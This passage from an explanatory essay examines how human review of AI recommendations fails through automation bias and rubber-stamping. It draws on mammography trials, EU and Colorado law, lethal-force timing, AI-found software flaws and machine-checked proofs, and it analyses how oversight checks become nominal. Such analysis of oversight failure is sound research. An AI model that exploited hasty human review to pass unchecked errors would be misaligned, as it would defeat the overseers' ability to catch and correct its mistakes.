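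The readers handled false alarms much better. On 14 healthy women's mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. But marks take time to check. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

In a third experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and switched to it in 33.9% when they had already judged the scan, so judging first made little difference. The rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2% when a heatmap showed which parts of the image had influenced the AI, but the heatmap round always came last, so practice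 may have helped too. Filippo Pesapane, who led the experiment, still warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Why both results can hold

The results don't conflict, because they measure different things. Overall accuracy is an average of accuracy on two kinds of cases:

overall accuracy = (1 − e) × R + e × W

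Here, e is the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, R is the radiologist's accuracy when it is right, and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues measured R and W, and found that W was very low. MASAI measured the overall result of a working system, in which e was presumably far below 30%. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the inexperienced group's drop from 79.7% to 19.8% lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points.

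MASAI's results already include any cancers that radiologists missed because a low AI score reassured them. There were apparently too few to outweigh the gains overall, but a woman whose cancer the AI scores as low-risk loses the second reader, and the low score may make the remaining one less watchful.

Lång and colleagues designed the trial to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI" by making radiologists slower to recall women with low scores and quicker to recall those with high ones. This helps only if the scores are accurate, because inaccurate scores would direct attention away from the women who need it.

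R and W are also fixed in the formula, but W might fall as the AI improves and errors become rarer. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow over time, though there was no sign of it during the 20 months of the trial. The gain in detection was 20% in the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full group. Hernström and colleagues think the increase may reflect radiologists learning to use the AI and trusting it more, but it could also be chance. Radiologists who knew they were in a trial may also have been unusually careful.

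### Conditions that made the trial work

Several features of MASAI would be hard to reproduce in other approval processes:

- The researchers could find out who had cancer. Biopsies settled the question for recalled women, and later diagnoses revealed many of the cancers that screening had missed. An insurer that hears only from the few patients who appeal has nothing comparable.
- They had evidence about the AI's errors before they relied on it. In earlier studies of the same version, 87–90% of the cancers that screening found had scored 10.
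- A score told the hospital where a second reader would be most useful. The trial saved effort on low-risk scans and kept two readers for the rest, so it didn't need to hurry every decision equally.
- Radiologists were willing to disagree with the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in its highest-risk 1%, an override rate of about 61%, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms.
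- Most readers were experts. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience, and nobody with two years or less could read alone.
- The trial had a safety limit. The researchers could have stopped it if detection had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women, and they monitored recall rates for an early sign of trouble.

The trial used one reading centre, one AI program and one make of mammography machine, so another hospital can't assume the same error rate. Even at the same hospital, a software update or a new machine could make the scores less accurate without anyone noticing. In an editorial quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms from its own population.

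## Laws on what counts as a human decision

Laws on automated decisions about credit and jobs mostly concern how a person reached a decision, because it is hard to show whether the decision was right. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job. In the Swedish screening trial, by contrast, researchers could check the readers' work because they later learned which women had cancer.

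These laws can stop a company from presenting a two-second approval as human judgement, but they are much less likely to make the company slow down. In many cases it can keep approving recommendations that quickly, accept that its decisions count as automated, and meet the extra duties that follow.

### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

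Europe's data protection authorities said in guidance finalised in 2018 that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, so paying someone just to click "approve" doesn't stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. Under the guidance, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

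The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the lender alone would have made the decision, and the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to.

This test is about reliance, so slowing down doesn't satisfy it. A loan officer could spend an hour on each file and still refuse everyone with a low score. Reliance is also hard to measure. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, but that would also happen if the scores were excellent and a careful officer independently reached the same conclusions. Override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

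Britain has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act sets no minimum time for that involvement.

The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would design its safeguards as if the system were acting alone. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

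### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls "automation bias". Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

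These duties were due to apply to such systems from August 2026. McClune (2026) says in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that most global companies now have until December 2027. She complains that nobody says exactly how to comply, how to enforce the requirement or who the overseer should be.

Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. A developer could meet the awareness requirement in Article 14 by displaying a warning, but Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click. Programmers who knew of security or privacy problems with AI agents were, if anything, more likely than others to approve the agents' actions without close review.

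The Act is stricter about software that identifies people at a distance, such as by matching faces on camera against a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This doubles the human work but helps only modestly if the reviewers are inattentive. If each stopped 13.6% of bad recommendations, as the testers did in Anthropic's coding trial, and their mistakes were independent, together they would stop about 25%.

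### Colorado asks for evidence of the review

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act covers important decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General adopted detailed rules under the Act on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text and explains what it means for recruiters.

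If an employer reviews a software-generated score, rank, classification or recommendation about a candidate before or during a decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. The table lists the kinds of evidence Staney describes, with examples of records an employer might keep and the weakness of each.

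| What the employer can show | A record that might show it | What the record could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person independently reviewed substantial other information | Notes, and a log of the files they opened | They may have opened a file without reading it |
| They had the time reasonably necessary | Caseload and working hours | They may not have used the time |
| They had the authority to conduct their own review | A written policy | Managers may discourage disagreement |
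| They had expertise in the subject | Qualifications and training | Experts can rubber-stamp too |
| The decision went against the software's output | The output and the decision | It says nothing about cases where they agreed |

The rules give the example of a manager who studies work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

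The reviewer's time was added late as a form of evidence. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two possible standards for public comment, and neither listed it. The first did list proof that the person had recorded a judgement before seeing the software's output. Such proof would be fairly hard to fake, because software can save the first answer before it reveals the recommendation. In the experiment with fictional aliens, answering first took hurried people only 14 seconds longer per puzzle and made them less likely to follow flawed advice.

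The department chose the second standard for its October draft, which presumed influence only if the decision was consistent with the output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate tool would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw said this penalised accuracy and weakened the incentive to review at all.

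Crenshaw is right about the first part. If a tool is right 95% of the time and a perfect reviewer checks it, 95 of every 100 decisions will match the tool's output even if the tool changed none of them. But a presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and a reviewer who examined the case should have some. As Staney reads the adopted rules, seeing the score is now enough to trigger the presumption, whether or not the decision matches it. This avoids treating agreement as proof of influence, but it covers more decisions.

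By contrast, California's new privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day, apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). They do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Like the state's separate law requiring a doctor to decide on medical necessity, this three-part test depends on what counts as reviewing.

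### Why rubber-stamping can still be cheaper

Real human review brings back some of the delay that automation removes. AFSA (2026), a trade association for lenders, told Colorado that businesses would need qualified reviewers, training, access to the primary evidence and a system for documenting reviews. It warned that they might have two months or less to prepare. USFN's *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules*, written for the mortgage industry, says that human intervention can slow down the process involved. The added work and delay are real, though both groups represent companies that would bear them.

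An employer can avoid much of this work, because failing to rebut the presumption isn't itself a violation. The employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the software played. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist". The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) notes that candidates have a right to this review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

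Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 applicants. Reading every application for six minutes takes 100 hours, while approving the software's rejections at five seconds each takes about 1.4 hours. If 5% of the rejected applicants then ask for a human review and each review takes an hour, the total rises to 51.4 hours. Quick approval still takes less time than reading every application until almost 10% of applicants ask for a review, not counting the work of sending notices. These numbers are invented, but Cigna's estimate of a 5% appeal rate suggests that people often don't appeal.

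In this example, human review restores nearly all the delay for the 50 people who asked for it and none for the other 950. That may be a sensible use of reviewers' time if the people with the strongest cases ask, but it protects people poorly if they don't realise that anything went wrong. The required notice should help if it gives specific reasons.

Screening can also save time by leaving some applications unread. In one example in the August draft, software selects ten of 87 applicants for interview. At six minutes each, a manager could read the ten applications in an hour, but would need 8.7 hours to read all 87. However carefully the manager studies those ten, nobody has examined the 77 that the software rejected. Both standards in the August notice therefore applied the presumption to output that screens what the decision-maker sees. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry,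 asked the department to accept that automatically sorting cases for human review doesn't materially influence a decision. That is reasonable if the software only sets the order in which a person reads every case, but not if it removes most cases first.

Colorado's rules may also take a while to have much effect. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the AI company xAI sued in April over the law that the current Act replaced. Staney says a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to fix a violation.

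### A five-second minimum before lethal force

A fixed minimum time is much easier to enforce than a requirement for real review. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik of the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Viteznik thinks this would give clearer protection than Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate" human judgement without saying what that involves.

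The main evidence comes from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers couldn't form even a basic picture of their surroundings. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helped less. Five seconds is in the middle of that range.

Viteznik supports an upper limit with research on telling friend from foe in combat, in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made identification noticeably worse. This support is weaker because the delays made the position data out of date, which is different from a person taking longer to think. A reviewer with live data could wait ten seconds without losing any accuracy.

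The proposal excludes systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, some of which must react within milliseconds. Commanders could waive the minimum when operations required it, or set a longer one where there were many civilians or the target was ambiguous.

One objection is that a country that waits will lose to one that doesn't. Viteznik accepts that a five-second wait would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian weapons firing at machine speed. But she argues that American forces already live with communication delays, and that fast air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot still leave a few seconds for a person to intervene. The waivers answer much of this objection, but commanders who treat every engagement as urgent could use them to avoid the rule altogether.

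Five seconds per target would add little delay to planned strikes. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, and five seconds for each, one after another, would have added 83 minutes in total. It would not delay strikes on targets that a commander had approved the day before.

The more serious objection is that five seconds is too short for the judgement that matters. A driver can see the road by looking up, but someone approving a strike may need information that isn't on the screen. A five-second pause would not have revealed that the building in Minab was a school. Israeli officers described spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, which is four times the five-second minimum and would therefore comply.

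The downing of the British Tornado doesn't settle whether a short pause is useful. Viteznik says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but according to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. If the inquiry is right, the crew had far more time than Viteznik's five-second minimum and still made the wrong decision. She acknowledges that the minimum wouldn't have fixed that problem, and argues only that it would make a fix possible.

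A minimum wait also doesn't ensure that anyone spends the time thinking. If 60 recommendations arrive together, their waiting periods run at the same time, so an operator could approve the whole batch after five seconds, an average of a twelfth of a second each. De Figueiredo and colleagues were skeptical of a minimum review time for judges for the same reason.

The right minimum review time also depends on the question. The EDPS notes that confirming a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Any single minimum would therefore be needlessly long for easy questions and too short for hard ones. A five-second minimum is most useful when a machine would otherwise fire before anyone could react, because it guarantees a person the chance to say no.

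### Green's case against oversight mandates

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He thinks the requirement can make matters worse by giving flawed systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can answer concerns about an unreliable algorithm by pointing to the person who signs off, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

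EDPS gives several examples that fit this argument. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to do so. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income data. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume.

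More time wouldn't have fixed either system's underlying fault, and reviewers may not want to fix it. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

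One good reply to Green is that dropping the requirement for a reviewer wouldn't make an agency drop its algorithm, and people harmed by a bad decision would have one fewer person to turn to. Another is that human review can work, as it did in the Swedish screening trial, where radiologists often disagreed with the AI's highest scores. The EDPS takes a middle position, that oversight should complement a sound system and never compensate for a defective one.

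Colorado's rules address only part of Green's criticism. They call for evidence that a person reviewed the case, but a diligent reviewer may still miss most of the software's mistakes. Planting known errors among the recommendations would directly measure how many a reviewer misses, but nothing in the evidence Staney lists requires this test.

Green would put the main check before an agency adopts the algorithm. The agency would have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This could delay a new system by months, but it needn't slow each decision much. If the assessment took 1,000 hours of staff time and the system handled 100,000 cases, it would add an average of 36 seconds of staff time per case. The agency would need to repeat the assessment whenever the software or the population changed enough to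 make the old evidence unreliable.

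## How much faster the whole process becomes

Green's assessment would add only 36 seconds to each case, but a wrong approval can take hours to correct. Whether quick approval speeds up the whole process therefore depends on how many bad recommendations it lets through and how long each takes to correct.

Claims about AI's speed often leave out human work. AI models supposedly complete professional tasks about 100 times faster than people, but Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that this figure counts only the model's running time and omits the time people spend specifying the task, verifying the result and fitting it into the rest of their work.

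### Adding rework to the calculation

The total working time for a batch of decisions is:

total time = N × (t + e × m × R)

Here, N is the number of decisions, t is the review time for each, e is the AI's error rate, m is the share of its errors that the reviewer misses, and R is the rework time for each missed error.

Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 decisions and each missed error takes five hours to fix. A careful reviewer takes six minutes per decision and misses 20% of the errors. A hasty reviewer takes six seconds and misses 90%.

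| AI error rate | Review | Time reviewing | Errors missed | Rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Careful | 100 h | 4 | 20 h | 120 h |
| 2% | Hasty | 1.7 h | 18 | 90 h | 91.7 h |
| 0.2% | Careful | 100 h | 0.4 | 2 h | 102 h |
| 0.2% | Hasty | 1.7 h | 1.8 | 9 h | 10.7 h |

The hasty reviewer works 60 times faster whether the AI is wrong 2% or 0.2% of the time. But the whole process becomes only 1.3 times faster at the 2% error rate, compared with 9.6 times faster at 0.2%.

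Fast approval saves 98.3 hours of reviewing. At a 2% error rate, it also lets through 14 more errors, so the whole process becomes slower if each error takes more than about seven hours to fix. At a 0.2% error rate, it lets through only 1.4 more errors, and the break-even point rises to about 70 hours per error.

The example probably overstates the benefit of careful review at the lower error rate. It assumes that the careful reviewer still misses only 20% of errors when one recommendation in 500 is bad, but someone who rarely sees an error may stop looking for them. If that reviewer missed 60%, the organisation would need about 164 hours of review for each extra error it stopped.

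An organisation can also review only some decisions carefully. In the Swedish screening trial, 7% of the scans contained 85% of the cancers found. Suppose software could similarly pick out 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and those 100 contained 17 of the 20 errors. Reviewing them carefully and the other 900 hastily would take 11.5 hours and miss about six errors. Rework would bring the total to 42 hours, less than half the total for reviewing everything hastily.

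This sum can't account for irreversible harm, because rework can't bring back someone killed in a mistaken strike. Entering a huge number for R would disguise a moral judgement as a time estimate. It is better to count such errors separately and, before looking at the hours saved, decide whether 18 of them instead of four would be acceptable. That separate count should also include harm from delay, since a patient may die while a careful reviewer works through the queue.

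### AI-found software flaws and the people who fix them

AI can now find security flaws in software much faster than people can fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models so they can look for flaws. Anthropic also uses Claude to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and change. The people who look after this software, called maintainers, are often volunteers, and they decide whether and when to release a fix for a flaw Anthropic reports.

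On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to counts by the security company VulnCheck cited in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that VulnCheck sells data on such flaws, and that Anthropic's own count of fixes is higher, at 629, because Anthropic includes every fix a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never answered the report. VulnCheck counts only entries with the status "fixed".

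The larger count seems fairer because it measures what happened to the software. It still leaves most reports without a fix, as the figures on the disclosure dashboard of Anthropic (2026) show:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude proposed a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received it after such a review | 1,862 |
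| Maintainers received it without one | 3,225 |
| A maintainer responded | 3,635 |
| A maintainer released a fix | 629 |

People slow the process at two points. The outside firms reproduce each flaw before confirming it and had reviewed only 17% of Claude's candidates. Anthropic calls this "the rate limiting step". Maintainers then had 5,087 reports to handle across 680 projects, and had released fixes for about 12% of them.

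The backlog is growing, although maintainers are fixing more flaws than before. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) had recorded 1,596 reports and 97 fixes by 22 May. Over the next 23 weeks, the totals rose by about 149 reports and 23 fixes a week. At that rate of fixing, the 4,458 reports without a fix would take maintainers almost four years, even if Anthropic sent no more. This somewhat overstates the work ahead, since some reports are false alarms and maintainers will decide that others don't need a fix.

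VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports a much bleaker trend, with only 15 more fixes between early September and early November. But it uses the narrower count, so it probably misses many fixes.

Anthropic has responded partly by moving the checking to the maintainers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a free scanner for projects that choose to join. Their maintainers sort through the findings themselves, so reports don't wait for an outside firm, but the extra work can lengthen the maintainers' own queue.

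Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. According to VulnCheck, 19 of the 34 published reports didn't describe security flaws, six described minor flaws and nine still awaited assessment. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the curl results, because a firm may confirm a real bug that the maintainer doesn't consider a security problem. Even so, the curl results suggest that skipping a check can leave the next person with more work.

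Maintainers might fix a larger share of reported flaws if each one were checked more carefully beforehand. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws and verifies each finding before reporting it with evidence the maintainer can follow. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported. That share is far above Anthropic's 12%, but Anthropic's reports have led to over six times as many fixes in total. For the security of software as a whole, the total may matter more than the share, provided the extra reports don't crowd out other urgent work.

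AI can also write the fixes, but someone still has to decide whether to accept them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models to repair six complex flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. A maintainer who approved such a fix in seconds could leave the software open to attack while believing it was safe.

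Those models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, are no longer the best available. In November, OpenAI announced a system on its *Research* page that had found, validated and written fixes for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Even if all the fixes are good, most users won't benefit until the kernel's maintainers accept them.

Companies that own the software they are fixing can move faster. Anthropic reported in May that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. Palo Alto Networks can assign paid engineers to the work and doesn't need an outside maintainer's agreement. The comparison doesn't show how much each advantage contributed, but it shows that the human limit depends partly on staffing and authority.

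### Machine-checked proofs

Checking can also become much faster without rubber-stamping, as it has in mathematics. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, rejects a proof if any step doesn't follow.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how waves focus. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and finished a Lean version the next day. Human checking can take far longer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes a 2013 proof by Harald Helfgott that every odd number greater than five is the sum of three primes. Helfgott had to repair the argument, which grew to more than 500 pages and was not formally checked until November 2026.

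Translating a proof into formal language used to be the slow part, taking experts a great deal of time, but AI has now sped it up. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result about whole numbers. By November, they could do it in 30 hours, almost nine times faster. Amdahl's law still applies, so the steps that stay slow limit the speed of the whole process, but verification is no longer one of them.

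Machine checking can also find errors that careful people miss. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

In the earlier example, suppose a machine check took six seconds of a person's time per decision and missed 1% of errors. At a 2% AI error rate, the 1,000 decisions would take 2.7 hours including rework, a speedup of 45 over careful human review. Hasty human review also took six seconds per decision but gave a speedup of only 1.3, entirely because it caught fewer errors.

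Lean can show that a theorem is true, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. In May, Meta said it had formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined OpenAI's 6 October release of results on 372 problems. They found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

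People can also easily assume that a machine check covers more than it does. OpenAI's six December papers on exotic four-dimensional spheres came with a Lean proof of the central theorem, that one such sphere exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the papers contain further results, including one that infinitely many exist. Someone who saw "checked in Lean" at the top of the papers could wrongly think it applied to every result.

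Comparing a formal statement with the original problem usually takes far less work than reading the whole proof. A mathematician can spend an hour on the comparison and still save months. This is a much better use of human review than clicking through every step, but an error in the statement would make the rest of the check irrelevant.

Faster checking also doesn't remove the delays that follow it. OpenAI finished the Lean proof of local smoothing on 19 October, after a formal check that took a day. It then consulted outside experts about how to release the proof and published it a week later, on 26 October. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes its new manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

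Most approval decisions can't be checked by a program the way Lean checks a proof. A computer can check that a medical bill carries a certain code, but no formal statement captures whether the patient needed the treatment. Software flaws can be partly checked by computer. A crash during a test proves that a program contains a bug, but a person may still have to judge whether an attacker could exploit the bug.

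### The dispute over what sets the pace

People disagree about how quickly AI will gain influence over important decisions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation more than the technology will. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years.

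They also see a growing gap between tasks with easily verified results, where AI has advanced quickly, and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. If this gap persists, more of AI's output will need slow human judgement than its success in mathematics suggests.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention. Kapoor and colleagues don't regard such delays as permanent or always desirable. They want to know whether computer simulations or regulatory changes could speed up drug testing.

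They argue against "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will simply remove these obstacles. A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, is that competition will push people out of the remaining steps. Pistillo and colleagues make this point about AI companies, but it applies to other competitors too.

An organisation that approves faster can deliver sooner or charge less. Competitors have to speed up their approvals or lose business, even if they would all prefer careful review. People therefore lose influence without anyone deciding to take it from them, even if they still officially approve everything.

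The rework calculation suggests that this pressure will increase as AI improves. At a 2% error rate, the hasty organisation is only 1.3 times as fast as a careful competitor, which might make up the difference in other ways. At 0.2%, the hasty organisation is nearly ten times as fast, and cost alone would make careful review very hard to sustain.

But an organisation can also gain a competitive advantage from haste that slows the whole process, if someone else does the rework. Suppose each missed error takes ten hours to fix. At a 2% error rate, the process takes 140 hours with careful review and about 182 with hasty review, including rework. If the organisation does only a tenth of the rework and its customers do the rest, it spends 104 hours with careful review and fewer than 20 with hasty review. Competition would then favour haste even though everyone together loses time, unless the law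 or a contract made the organisation pay for its mistakes.

### Repeated decisions and joint decisions

The competition argument works best for decisions that one organisation makes repeatedly and can delegate to software. People no longer approve each order in stock trading, and Anthropic has made automatic checks the default in Claude Code. The software company that He and colleagues studied let far more code through without human review. None of these changes required agreement across society.

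However, people also approve quickly when they have no competitors. Utah's judges spent a median of three minutes on search warrants, though they would not have lost work to anyone by taking ten. A steady queue, applications that usually look fine and little news of mistakes may be enough to make people hurry. An agreement among competitors to slow down would therefore remove only one reason for haste.

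Faster approval also doesn't produce an equal gain in results. With auto mode, Claude's uninterrupted stretches of work grew far more than its users' output did. Kapoor and colleagues' argument explains this well, because people still have to choose the work, review it and put it to use.

Their argument is stronger still for rare decisions that need several parties' consent, such as a treaty or a company merger, because one party saves little time by hurrying alone. Suppose five parties each take 20 days and decide in turn, for a total of 100 days. If one approves instantly, the others still need 80 days, a speedup of 1.25. If all five deliberate at the same time, the process takes as long as the slowest party, so the others save no time by hurrying.

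The parties may also have good reasons to wait. A government that signs a treaty quickly gives up the chance to bargain for better terms, and a company's shareholders may hold out for a higher price. Those interests would remain even if AI drafted the documents and answered questions within minutes. As with new regulations, some of the delay exists so that people outside the organisation can object.

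Competition can still speed up joint decisions if it threatens all the parties at once. Allied governments that fear losing a war may agree in days to something they would normally negotiate for years. But this requires a shared sense of urgency, which competition between the parties would tend to undermine.

Frequent decisions can also depend on other people's consent, as they do in open-source software. Anthropic can have thousands of agents search for flaws, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept a fix. Palo Alto Networks controls both steps in its own products. How often a decision occurs may therefore matter less than whether the organisation that wants it made quickly has the authority to make it.

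AI's influence can grow large even when joint decisions are slow, because a single agreement can delegate many later decisions to it. Suppose a bank's board, its regulator and its insurer take a year to agree that software may approve loans under $50,000. The software could then approve thousands of loans a day without further approval from any of them. Kapoor and colleagues would be right about the year it took to reach the agreement, and the competition argument would describe what followed.

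The same slow consent can make a bad arrangement hard to undo. If changing the rule also requires all three parties to agree, the software could keep approving loans for a year after one of them notices a serious problem. To avoid this, the agreement could let any one of them suspend the software immediately but require all three to agree before it restarts.
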